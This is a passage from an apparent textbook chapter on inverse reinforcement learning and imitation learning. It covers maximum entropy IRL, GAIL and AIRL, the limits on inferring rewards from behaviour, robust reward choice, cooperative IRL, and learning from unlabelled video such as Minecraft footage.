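The guarantee holds only for what the features measure. If the demonstrator also avoids streets near schools and no feature records schools, a policy can match every count and still drive past schools. Several different policies can also match the demonstrator equally well. If three routes to work are 10, 12 and 14 miles long and the driver's average is 12, the agent could always take the middle route, alternate between the shortest and the longest, or take each a third of the time.

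### Maximum entropy

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) settles this choice by picking the most evenly spread distribution that matches the demonstrator's feature counts. The measure of spread is the entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), where ζ is a trajectory, such as a complete route. In the example, each of the three routes gets a probability of one third. Always taking the middle route would express a preference that the average gives no evidence for.

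The form of the distribution follows from calculus. Let f_ζ be the feature counts of trajectory ζ. Maximising the entropy while holding the average feature counts fixed, with one multiplier θ per feature, gives the condition

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f_ζ + constant = 0

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f_ζ)

The multipliers are the reward weights. A trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its reward, so trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely. Unlike Ng and Russell's condition, this model allows for a demonstrator who doesn't always make the best choice.

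The weights that best explain the demonstrations are those with the highest average log-probability. If f̃ is the demonstrator's average feature counts, that quantity is

L(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ)

The derivative of log Z(θ) is Σ f_ζ exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ), which equals Σ P(ζ) f_ζ, the average feature counts that the model predicts. The gradient is then

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ

or demonstrated minus expected feature counts. If the demonstrator drives more motorway miles than the model predicts, training raises the weight on motorway miles. It stops when the two averages agree, which is Abbeel and Ng's condition again. When actions have predictable results, L has a single peak, so training cannot get stuck at a false solution.

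### A driver with two routes

Suppose a driver takes route A three times in four and route B otherwise. Under the maximum entropy model,

P(A) / P(B) = exp(R_A − R_B) = 3

so R_A − R_B = ln 3, or about 1.10. This assumes a temperature of 1. The temperature is a number that divides all rewards before the exponential and controls how random the choices are. At a temperature of 2, the same behaviour would imply a difference of 2.20. Reward models trained on people's comparisons of two answers use the same formula.

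Gradient training finds the same value. If the only feature is 1 for route A and 0 for route B, the demonstrated average is 0.75. With a weight of 0, the model predicts 0.5 and the gradient is 0.25. Increasing the weight by 0.25 raises the prediction to 0.56 and lowers the gradient to 0.19, and the steps keep shrinking as the weight approaches 1.10. If the driver had always taken A, the gradient would never reach zero and the weight would grow without limit, so designers usually add a penalty on large weights.

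The model improves on cloning when its feature measures something the driver cares about. If A is 5 minutes faster and the driver cares only about travel time, each minute saved is worth 0.22. When roadworks add 10 minutes to A, the model predicts that the driver will take it only 25% of the time, whereas a clone that had learned to choose A 75% of the time would go on doing so. If a new route C opens that is as fast as A, the model predicts probabilities of 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7 for A, B and C, although no demonstration contains C. These predictions are wrong if the driver prefers A for its view.

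Economists have used the same choice formula since the 1970s, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the economic and machine learning models are nearly identical for sequences of choices as well. Economists explain the randomness differently, by assuming that the driver always makes the best choice but knows things the observer does not, such as a parcel to drop off along route B.

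### Computing the expected counts

Only the smallest problems have few enough trajectories to list. Even the cup robot has about 10³⁰ possible action sequences. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing trajectories by making two passes over the environment. The backward pass starts at the destination and computes, for each location, the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways to continue from there. Each action's probability is its share of that sum. The forward pass starts at the origin and uses these probabilities to compute how often the driver is expected to visit each location. Multiplying the visits by the features gives the expected counts.

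They tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and the reward had weights for 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and sharpness of turns. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips, then gave it the start and end of each remaining trip.

| Method | Average share of the route's distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
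|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action model, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Travel time alone predicts most of a taxi's route, and the maximum entropy model correctly predicts about one percentage point more of the distance than the best earlier method. That earlier method models each action separately, which distorts the probabilities of whole routes. If three equally good routes lead to work and two of them share their first street, it gives those two a probability of 25% each and the third 50%, while the maximum entropy model gives each route a third.

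The 2008 formula is only approximate when actions have uncertain results. It weights each outcome by the exponential of its reward, so it overrates gambles with a small chance of a large reward. Suppose one action pays 1 for certain and another has a 1% chance of paying 10 and otherwise pays nothing. The gamble has an expected reward of only 0.1, but its weight is 0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99, or about 221, against e¹ ≈ 2.7 for the safe action. The formula therefore predicts that the demonstrator will gamble 99% of the time. A 2010 version by Ziebart and others, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices, not the randomness of the world, and predicts 29%.

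### Training against a discriminator

The two passes need a complete model of the environment and a manageable number of situations, and a robot with a camera has neither. In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which needs only recordings of the demonstrator and the ability to run the policy.

GAIL trains a second network, the discriminator, alongside the policy. It receives a situation s and an action a, and outputs D(s, a), its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the demonstrator. Rawat and Rust give the full objective as

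min over π, max over D: E_demonstrator[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy and λ sets how strongly training favours varied actions. Each round has three steps. The policy runs in the environment, the discriminator trains to separate the new pairs from the demonstrator's, and the policy trains by reinforcement learning with −log(1 − D(s, a)) as its reward. A pair that the discriminator rates at 0.9 earns 2.3, and one rated at 0.1 earns 0.1.

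The discriminator's reward addresses the compounding errors of behavioural cloning. When the robot drifts into situations that the demonstrator never visited, the discriminator detects them and the reward falls, so the robot learns to avoid these situations or return to familiar ones. Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't need anyone to label the new situations, but the robot has to practise.

The two-route driver shows why GAIL does not produce a reusable reward. For a given policy, the best possible discriminator outputs

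D(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / (d_E(s, a) + d_π(s, a))

where d_E and d_π measure how often the demonstrator and the policy produce that pair. If the policy takes each route half the time, D is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6 for A and 0.25/0.75 = 0.33 for B. The rewards are 0.92 and 0.41, which push the policy towards A. Once it takes A three times in four (ignoring the small effect of the entropy term), D is 0.5 for both routes and both earn 0.69. The policy is now correct, but the reward no longer favours A. Training a new agent on it would teach that agent nothing about the driver's preference.

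Even before that point, the reward depends on which situations the current policy and the environment together produce. Barnes's comparison of imitation methods accordingly lists GAIL as learning a policy but no reward.

### Recovering a reusable reward

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Justin Fu and colleagues published in 2018, changes the form of the discriminator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

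Here s′ is the next situation, and g and h are learned functions. The formula now includes the policy's action probability, so the network f can stay informative when the policy is correct. In the two-route example, D = 0.5 requires f = ln π, which is ln 0.75 for A and ln 0.25 for B. The difference is 1.10, the same as under maximum entropy.

The terms with h have the same form as the shaping bonus that rewards a robot for progress. They are included because a demonstrator may choose an action for its later results. A person grasps a cup to put it on the shelf, so f is high for grasping even if nobody values the grasp itself. Ideally, h captures this future value, leaving only the actual goal in g. After training, the designer discards h and uses g as the reward.

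Fu and colleagues tested transfer by disabling two legs of a simulated four-legged ant robot after the reward had been learned. The GAIL policy failed completely, but with AIRL's reward the ant learned a new crawling gait. Their proof that g equals the true reward up to a constant applies only when the environment has no randomness and both the true reward and g depend only on the situation. If the reward also depends on actions, for example by penalizing the effort of moving a heavy arm, g and h can trade off against each other and the separation is only approximate.

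### The cost of the inner loop

Basic inverse methods solve a reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward. If a robot needs a million steps of practice for each change, 500 changes would take 500 million steps.

One remedy is to stop each inner problem early. Guided cost learning, a 2016 method that extended maximum entropy to neural network rewards, improves the policy for only a few iterations before it updates the reward again. The policy is then not optimal for the current reward, so the method reweights its trajectories to estimate the expected feature counts. GAIL and AIRL alternate in a similar way. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) describes this alternation as a game between a reward player and a policy player. If both use suitable learning rules, the remaining optimisation error after K rounds shrinks as 1/√K,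 so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Proofs that small policy updates can achieve this rate cover only fairly simple environments.

Other methods remove the inner problem. In 1993, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller proposed estimating how often people choose each action in each situation directly from the data. If the reward is a weighted sum of K known features, most of the computation then goes into solving K + 1 systems of linear equations once, at the start. However, errors in the estimated frequencies carry over into the weights. GLADIUS, a 2025 method, instead trains neural networks on recorded transitions. One network estimates the value of taking an action and continuing well afterwards, and another estimates the value of what comes next. The estimated reward is the first value minus the discounted second value. GLADIUS needs no simulator, but the designer must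 already know the reward of one action in every situation.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a 2024 study of route choice in Google Maps. The team inferred a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips. The inferred preferences trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and Rawat and Rust report that the resulting recommendations improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24%. A reward is useful for route planning because the same preferences apply to every destination. This one is not compact, with more than three parameters per trip, although Ng and Russell had argued that a reward often describes behaviour far more compactly than a policy does.

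### Equal data: reward or clone?

In purely theoretical work, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also study how many demonstrations the inference requires. They measure error by the KL divergence, which is the average gap between the log-probability of a demonstrated trajectory under the demonstrator's true behaviour and under the learned policy. Earlier error bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank as 1/√n with n demonstrations. For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, their bound scales as d/n once n is large enough. In a predictable environment where the features fully explain the demonstrator, the average error approaches d/(2n), which is 0.011 for 1,000 trips and 22 features, the number used in the taxi study. No method can estimate the weights at a faster rate in that setting, apart from logarithmic factors.

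Their analysis also shows that, in a predictable environment, maximum entropy inference is equivalent to behavioural cloning restricted to policies that some candidate reward would produce. Cloning has the same d/n rate when the policy is a simple function of d features. With equal data, the method whose assumption is simpler and closer to the truth therefore performs better.

Inferring the reward works better than learning a policy directly when a few preferences produce complicated behaviour. A taxi driver's turn at a junction depends on the destination and on the roads beyond it, so a direct policy would have to represent a huge number of combinations, while the reward needs 22 weights.

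Inferring a reward can also have the advantage over copying actions when actions are continuous. The exponential error growth shown by Simchowitz and colleagues applies to learners that cannot practise in the environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a method with access to the environment avoids it if the true reward is among the candidates. A learner that is driving, for example, then only has to match the totals that matter to the reward, such as distance from the centre of the lane, rather than every steering angle. The bound on how far its return falls short of the demonstrator's shrinks as 1/√n.

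Cloning does better than inferring a reward when the behaviour is simple but the candidate rewards cannot explain it. For example, a driver may take the second exit at a roundabout out of habit, although the first is faster. A clone can learn this from a few trips, while a reward built from travel time and road type will keep predicting the first exit. Cloning also has a large advantage when practice is slow or dangerous. A robot that infers what the demonstrator wants can break cups while its policy learns from each new reward, and comparing the methods on equal numbers of demonstrations leaves out this damage.

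## When does behaviour fail to reveal intentions?

Someone who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) use this example in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* to introduce a basic difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning. Even with unlimited demonstrations and a perfect model of the environment, many rewards explain the same behaviour. Some differences between these rewards are harmless, but others would lead a robot to do the opposite of what the demonstrator wanted.

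### Many rewards for one behaviour

The simplest case is a constant reward. If every step of a fixed-length task gives a reward of 5, all policies get the same return, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. A learner can rule out a constant reward by assuming that the demonstrator uses every optimal action, which implies that the actions she never takes are worse.

Potential shaping is harder to rule out. Like the progress bonus for sparse rewards, it adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Unlike a designer who chose Φ herself, a learner that infers a reward can't determine how much of that reward is shaping.

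Suppose the cup robot's task has three situations: the cup is on the table, in the hand or on the shelf. The true reward is 1 for moving the cup from hand to shelf, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 2 for the table, 5 for the hand and 0 for the shelf, where the task ends.

| Move | True reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table to hand | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hand to shelf | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |

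Taken at face value, the new reward describes someone who enjoys grasping cups and hates putting them on shelves, yet it leads to the same behaviour. The return from the table is 2.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −1.1, which is 2 less than the 0.9 under the true reward. If the robot waits for one step first, the reward for waiting is 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 and the return is −0.2 + 0.9 × (−1.1) = −1.19, which is also 2 less than the 0.81 under the true reward.

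The added terms cancel because each step adds γΦ(s′) and the next step, which counts γ times as much, subtracts Φ(s′). Only −Φ(table) remains. Every path from the table therefore loses 2 points, and the ranking of paths does not change.

With three situations and four actions, a reward function has 12 numbers, one for each combination. The policy has only 9 free probabilities, because the four in each situation must add up to 1. The remaining three degrees of freedom in the reward correspond to the values of Φ, one for each situation.

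Rawat and Rust give the extreme example of using the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probabilities as the reward, which fits the behaviour without explaining any of it. This reward fits the driver with two routes perfectly, but like a clone, it still favours route A three to one when roadworks slow that route. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that cloning with a given set of policies is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning with the logarithms of those policies as the candidate rewards.

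Behaviour also only loosely constrains the reward in states the demonstrator never visits. Suppose she could also have ended the task by putting the cup on a hot stove instead of the shelf. If she always acts optimally, any reward below 1 for the stove fits her behaviour, whether it is 0.9 or −1,000. A robot that finds the shelf full therefore has no basis for choosing between the stove and the floor.

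A demonstrator who sometimes errs reveals more in principle, but it may take many demonstrations. Under the maximum entropy model at a temperature of 1, a stove reward of −5 gives the stove a probability of about 0.25%. There is then a 78% chance that a set of 100 demonstrations contains no such mistake, in which case it looks the same as if the reward were −500.

### Strong preference or careless choice

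The driver's 3-to-1 preference fits a reward difference of ln 3 (about 1.10) at a temperature of 1, or 2 ln 3 (about 2.20) at a temperature of 2. A driver who cares twice as much about her route but chooses twice as carelessly therefore behaves the same way.

This matters when a navigation system has to weigh her wishes against someone else's. If it serves her alone, A is the better route in either case. Suppose her passenger chooses B twice as often as A when he drives. If their temperatures are equal, his preference for B is worth ln 2, or 0.69, and the system chooses A. If his temperature is twice hers, his preference is worth 1.39, and the system chooses B. Recordings of their driving can't show which of these cases is true.

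### Why simplicity does not settle it

A temperature parameter models only random errors in choice. People also forget, procrastinate and misjudge odds, so a learner may have to infer how a person plans as well as what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a learner cannot separate the two from behaviour alone, even if it favours simple explanations.

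"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" models a person as a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns a reward into a policy and contains all her skills and biases. A pair explains her policy π if p(R) = π. Without further assumptions, any reward can explain her policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs π.

An obvious remedy is to choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any program that produces a correct pair can also produce π, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines then turn π into one of these absurd explanations:

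- She wants nothing, and her planner outputs π regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she plans perfectly.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and she always picks the worst action.

The absurd pairs are therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest correct pair. A realistic pair is probably much longer, because it must specify every bias and its size. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic pair is longer, since nobody has formally defined a realistic explanation.

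Another part of the argument does not depend on the conjecture. For any realistic pair of planner and reward, one can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back before using it. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is only slightly longer. Someone who misses her train most mornings may want to catch it and plan badly, or want to miss it and plan well, and the two explanations are almost equally simple. The proof assumes a programming language that can express such operations briefly, as ordinary languages can.

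Without assumptions about how a person plans, more observation does not help, because even complete knowledge of what she would do in every situation does not reveal her intentions. Whatever policy a robot then adopts, some reward function compatible with her behaviour makes its shortfall from the best policy at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Are modest assumptions enough?

One reply is that people are usually roughly rational, and that a learner needs to assume little more than this. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a precise version of this claim. Suppose that in every situation the demonstrator takes every action occasionally and the best action more often than any other. A learner that assumes her choice probabilities follow the exponential formula will then infer a reward with the correct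 optimal policies for that environment, even if the assumption is wrong.

Suppose a driver choosing among three routes takes the best one 70% of the time, the worst 25% and the middle one 5%. The learner will wrongly rank the worst route above the middle one, but it will still choose the best.

This assumption excludes the sign-reversed person, who takes the worst action most often. It also excludes the person who has firm habits but wants nothing, since all her actions would tie for best and she would have to take them equally often. It does not exclude the person who wants to do whatever she mostly does. Wrongly concluding that she wants this is harmless in the original environment, because what she mostly does there is also best.

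The theorem's condition is necessary as well as sufficient. People violate it whenever their most frequent choice is a mistake. For example, a commuter who misses most of her trains and a driver who always takes the slower exit at a roundabout both violate this condition. Even a demonstrator who follows the maximum causal entropy model can violate it, because she favours situations that leave her many acceptable options.

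The reply therefore works for occasional errors but not for the systematic ones that concerned Armstrong and Mindermann. It also relies on a premise that behaviour alone can't confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that learners need such premises, which they call normative assumptions. They suggest that people share some of them, because people often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes.

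### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Every method of inferring rewards assumes a rule connecting reward and behaviour, and no simple rule fits people exactly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how much error a wrong rule can cause in the inferred reward. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies identically) to 1 (they rank them in opposite orders).

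A wrong temperature causes no error on this scale, because it only multiplies the reward by a positive number. But if the designer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the dynamics, the worst-case error is at least about 0.5.

Potential shaping shows how a small error in the assumed discount factor can matter. Let the potential Φ be 1,000 when the cup is in the hand and 0 elsewhere. If the shaping is computed with γ = 0.9, moving the cup from table to hand gives a reward of 900, and moving it from hand to shelf gives 1 − 1,000 = −999. Discounted at 0.9, the return is 900 − 899.1 = 0.9, the same as without shaping. Discounted at 0.91, it is 900 − 909.09 = −9.09, so leaving the cup on the table, for a return of 0, is better. A learner that assumes 0.9 may infer this reward even if the demonstrator's real discount factor is 0.91. Estimates of people's discount factors vary by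 far more than 0.01.

Small errors in the observed policy can also have large effects on the inferred reward. A driver who takes A 51% of the time seems to prefer it, but if the recordings show 49%, she seems to prefer B. The distance between the two inferred rewards is 1, although a nearly indifferent driver would lose little from the mistake.

These results concern the worst case, and a value of 1,000 for holding a cup is implausible. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the candidate rewards may avoid some of the failures, as long as the true reward is still among them. They also cite other researchers' experiments in which a wrong model of the demonstrator caused large errors and a more accurate one reduced them.

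### What an ambiguous reward is still good for

Whether ambiguity matters depends on what the designer wants to do with the reward. The table covers the case where data is unlimited and the model of the demonstrator is correct.

| Use of the inferred reward | Demonstrator who always acts optimally | Demonstrator who follows the maximum entropy model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best policy in the same environment | Works if she uses all equally good actions | Works |
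| Rank all policies in the same environment | Fails in nearly all environments | Works |
| Predict the effect of a known bonus, with unchanged dynamics | No guarantee | Works if the temperature is known |
| Plan with changed dynamics or a changed discount factor | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The last row is the most troubling, because the ability to cope with change was the main reason to infer a reward.

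Suppose a demonstrator operates a worn gripper that delivers the cup 80% of the time and drops it 20% of the time. One possible reward function gives 1 for a delivery and 0 for a drop, while another gives 0 for a delivery and 4 for a drop. An attempt earns 0.8 on average under either, so both explain her behaviour. With a new gripper that delivers 95% of the time, an attempt earns an average of 0.95 under the first and 0.2 under the second. A robot that used the second would prefer the worn gripper.

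Skalse and Abate prove that no standard model of the demonstrator rules out such failures. If the dynamics change in even one situation, some pairs of rewards that fit the old behaviour rank policies in opposite, or almost opposite, orders in the new environment. Making the reward depend only on the situation and the action rules out the gripper example, but potential shaping is still possible. The amount shaping adds then depends on the average Φ of the next situation, and therefore on the old dynamics.

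Inferred rewards have nevertheless transferred, for example to the simulated ant that lost the use of two legs. Under the theorem, the data alone can't guarantee this, but practical systems also restrict which rewards they can infer. The taxi model had 22 weights for a whole city's roads, so it could not represent an arbitrary Φ.

### Narrowing the candidates

Such restrictions are one remedy, if they are true. For rewards that change over time, Shehab and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds the explanation with the fewest changes, which is the right choice if the person's goals rarely change. Economists often fix the reward of one action in each situation. In a study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers assumed that a reader who quits a story gets nothing further from it. This assumption removes the freedom to choose Φ. If the fixed value is wrong,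 the model may still fit the behaviour perfectly but mispredict what happens after a change.

Observing the demonstrator in a second environment can replace some of these assumptions. Let x be the reward for delivering the cup and y the reward for dropping it, and suppose that not trying is worth 0. Her choices with the worn gripper reveal that

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8

If she also uses a gripper that succeeds only half the time, her choices reveal that 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5. Together the two equations give x = 1 and y = 0. Rawat and Rust cite a general proof that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determine the reward up to a constant. They also cite a result showing that demonstrators with different planning horizons can reveal both the reward and the discount factors.

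These methods assume that the reward stays the same across environments or people, and that the model of how people choose is correct. They do not resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because reversing both a person's reward and their planner, the process that turns rewards into actions, would leave their behaviour unchanged in every environment.

A learner can also ask active queries, which are questions it selects because the possible answers would rule out different candidates. The cup robot could ask whether the stove or the floor is the worse place for a cup, which no number of successful deliveries would show. The answer helps only if the person understands the question and her answers reflect the same wishes as her actions. For example, someone may say that she prefers the healthy lunch and then buy the other one.

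### Acting without knowing the reward

When several candidates remain, most methods pick one arbitrarily and plan as if it were correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option whose worst-case loss is smallest:

x* = argmin over x of max over r in 𝓡 of L(r, x)

Here 𝓡 is the set of rewards that fit all the evidence, and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. Suppose the shelf is full and two candidate rewards remain.

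| Where the cup goes | First candidate | Second candidate | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Floor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Counter | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The counter limits the loss to 0.3, although it is not the best place under either candidate. Lazzati and Metelli call this loss the uninformativeness of the evidence for the task. If it is too high, the designer knows the robot needs more evidence before it acts. The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in 𝓡, so a wrong model of the demonstrator can invalidate it. The calculation can also be difficult, and their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles only tasks that estimate how strongly someone prefers one policy to another.

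*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) addresses changed dynamics. It uses demonstrations from one environment, such as a test track, and recorded transitions from another, such as city streets. The usual approach estimates the reward from the demonstrations and then plans in the second environment. The paper's coupled method solves the equations for both environments together, as a minimax problem in which one set of functions estimates values and another searches for where the equations fail.

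The coupled method is less sensitive to errors in the first environment's equations. In the usual approach, such an error contributes a proportional term to the final error. The coupled method cancels that term, although other sampling errors remain. Experiments with a simulator of sepsis patients agreed with this analysis.

In minimax transfer, Hao and colleagues assume that the demonstrator follows the maximum entropy model, and they select one reward by fixing its average value in each situation in advance. The method transfers that reward more accurately, but it includes no check for whether the designer fixed the right values. Despite its name, it doesn't protect against the worst compatible reward. It also needs data from the first environment that cover the situations the robot will encounter in the second.

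### A demonstrator who knows the machine is learning

All these methods assume that the demonstrator acts as she normally would, without trying to teach the machine observing her. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which models the interaction as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but at the start only the person knows what it is. The person therefore has a reason to teach, and the robot has a reason to ask questions or wait for more evidence.

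The best demonstration can change when the demonstrator knows that a machine is learning from her. Suppose route A is both faster and prettier than route B. A driver who cares only about the view would normally take A, which leaves the car unable to tell whether she values speed or scenery. If she knows that the car is learning, she may take a slow, scenic detour once. The detour takes ten minutes longer but improves the routes that the car later chooses for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as one would without a learner is, in general, not the best way to demonstrate.

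The benefit depends on the car and its owner understanding each other. If the car treats the detour as ordinary driving, it may infer that its owner likes slow roads. Even if it recognises the detour as a lesson, it still needs a model of how she chooses her lessons, so bad teaching can mislead it just as bad planning can.

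## What can an agent learn from video that records no actions?

Behavioural cloning needs the demonstrator's action for every observation, and most recordings of people doing things don't include it. A cooking video shows a hand lifting a cup, but not the motor commands a robot would need to do the same, and the hand has different joints from the robot's gripper. Even in a computer game, where every player controls the same character, a video shows the screen but not which keys the player pressed.

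Such video is plentiful, however. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (*Video PreTraining (VPT)*, 2022) found about 270,000 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. They kept the 70,000 hours with a clean picture and the right game mode. Recording that much play and the keypresses would have cost millions of dollars.

### Inferring the missing actions

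An inverse dynamics model infers which action led from one observation to the next. If the robot's hand is 2 centimetres further left in the second of two frames, the command was almost certainly "left". A policy has a harder problem, because it sees only the first frame and must guess where the demonstrator was going to move the hand. The two networks predict the same action from different information:

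policy: π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

inverse dynamics model: p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, …, o_T)

The method has four steps:

1. Record a small set of demonstrations with their actions.
2. Train the inverse dynamics model on this set.
3. Run it on the unlabelled video to fill in an action for every frame.
4. Train a policy on the result by behavioural cloning, using only past and present frames as input.

Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play Minecraft while software recorded the keyboard and mouse. From 1,962 hours of recordings, their inverse dynamics model learned to identify keypresses with 90.6% accuracy in recordings it had not seen. It was about 100 times more data-efficient than a policy cloned from the same recordings.

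The researchers then labelled the 70,000 hours and cloned them. The resulting policy learned to chop down trees, which is very hard to learn from reward alone. Collecting one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, and a policy that attacked at random half the time would manage that about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. The cloned policy also turned logs into planks and planks into crafting tables, but it made only 0.19 tables per hour of play, against 5.44 for the contractors. After further cloning on recordings of contractors building houses, it made 59 times as many planks and began to make wooden and stone tools. Stone tools appeared only if the first stage had used all 70,000 hours. (Reinforcement learning later took the policy as far as diamond tools.)

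The labelled set could have been much smaller. Baker and colleagues varied its size and found that policies crafted nothing when the inverse dynamics model had trained on less than 10 hours of labelled data, and improved little or not at all beyond 100 hours. They estimated the cost of the necessary recordings at about $2,000.

Minecraft suits this method unusually well because the contractors used the same controls as the players in the videos and reached most of the situations that the videos show. Some earlier methods collected the labelled set from the agent's own attempts, so the inverse dynamics model was unreliable on anything the agent could not yet do. The method is harder to apply to a video of a person cooking, because the person's movements were not produced by robot commands that the model could recover.

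### Learning the actions as well

A latent action model begins without any action labels and learns its own code for what happens between frames. It consists of two networks trained together. The encoder receives both frames and outputs a code z. The decoder receives the first frame and the code, and must predict the second frame:

zₜ = g(sₜ, sₜ₊₁)

loss = |sₜ₊₁ − p(s₀, …, sₜ, zₜ)|

Here s is a frame or a network's summary of it, g is the encoder, and p is the decoder, which may also use earlier frames. Suppose the video shows a robot that can move in four ways against a still background, and z can take only four values. The decoder already has the first frame, so the most useful information z can add is which way the robot moved. Training therefore tends to assign one value of z to each movement.

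The code z must hold little information because the encoder's input includes the frame to be predicted. If z had as many numbers as a frame, the encoder could copy the second frame into it. The prediction would be perfect, but the code would not represent actions and would be useless in any other scene. Designers prevent this by limiting z to a fixed list of values, adding noise that destroys fine detail, or penalising codes with many large numbers.

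*Segment to Focus* (2026) describes the usual way to turn codes into real actions. A policy first learns, by cloning, to output the code that fits the current observation. A small additional network then learns from a few labelled trajectories to translate codes into real actions. In the four-movement example, a few labelled frames would be enough to show that the third code means "left".

This works only if the codes represent the robot's actions, but the loss measures every change in the picture. Suppose the arm covers 5% of the image and a person walking past covers 20%, and the first frame doesn't show where either will go next. If their pixels change by similar amounts, encoding the person's movement reduces the error four times as much as encoding the arm's. A moving camera can change nearly every pixel. Making the code narrower may worsen the problem, because it will leave out the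 arm's small movement first.

In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove for linear models that the standard loss puts such outside changes into the code. Their analysis supports two remedies. One is to predict, instead of pixels, a representation that leaves out most of the background. The other is to use some real action labels while learning the code, which makes the code for an action more consistent across backgrounds. The second remedy makes the method less appealing because it requires labels the designer lacked.

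### Latent actions from uncurated video

Most latent action models have learned from games or robot recordings, where little moves except the agent. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses a large collection of YouTube videos, which include moving cameras, crowds and agents with different bodies. Its model predicts the summaries of frames produced by V-JEPA 2, an existing video network, and represents each latent action with 128 numbers.

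One test of whether the encoder was copying the next frame was to join unrelated clips and measure the prediction error at the cut. If the code contained the whole next frame, the model would predict the new scene as easily as a continuation of the old one. The error at least doubled in every version of the model, so the codes did not contain the whole frame.

The codes also transferred between videos. A code taken from a man walking left made a flying ball move left in the predicted video. In a scene with two people, a walking code moved only the person nearest to the original walker's position in the picture. The codes therefore describe movement at a place in the image, relative to the camera, rather than the action of a particular body.

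To use such codes, a robot must translate its commands into them, and the translation depends on the camera. Garrido and colleagues trained a controller that takes a command and a summary of the current scene and outputs the matching code. Without the summary, the arm stayed still in the predictions whatever the command. They trained the controller on DROID, a dataset of robot-arm recordings labelled with actions, for 3,000 steps of 256 two-second clips each. The clips total about 430 hours including repeats, so training used at most that much labelled data.

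The test was to plan a short arm movement. Given the current image and a goal image from three steps later, the system searched for commands whose predicted outcome came closest to the goal. The table shows the average distance, in centimetres, between the planned and recorded movements over 64 episodes.

| Type of code | Narrowest | Medium | Widest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 49 | 11 | 10 |
| Mostly zeros | 33 | 18 | 13 |
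| Fixed list of values | 18 | – | 14 |

V-JEPA 2-AC, which was trained with real actions from the start, had an error of 15 centimetres, and the best model trained this way had an error of 5. The YouTube model is therefore competitive, although its best error is twice that of the best model trained with real actions. The error is the difference between planned and recorded movements over less than a second, so it doesn't show whether a robot would complete a task.

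More YouTube video did not clearly improve planning, but adding the more relevant DROID recordings to the codes' training data, without their action labels, reduced the best error to 6 centimetres. The controller still needed those labels afterwards.

### Hand movements as labels

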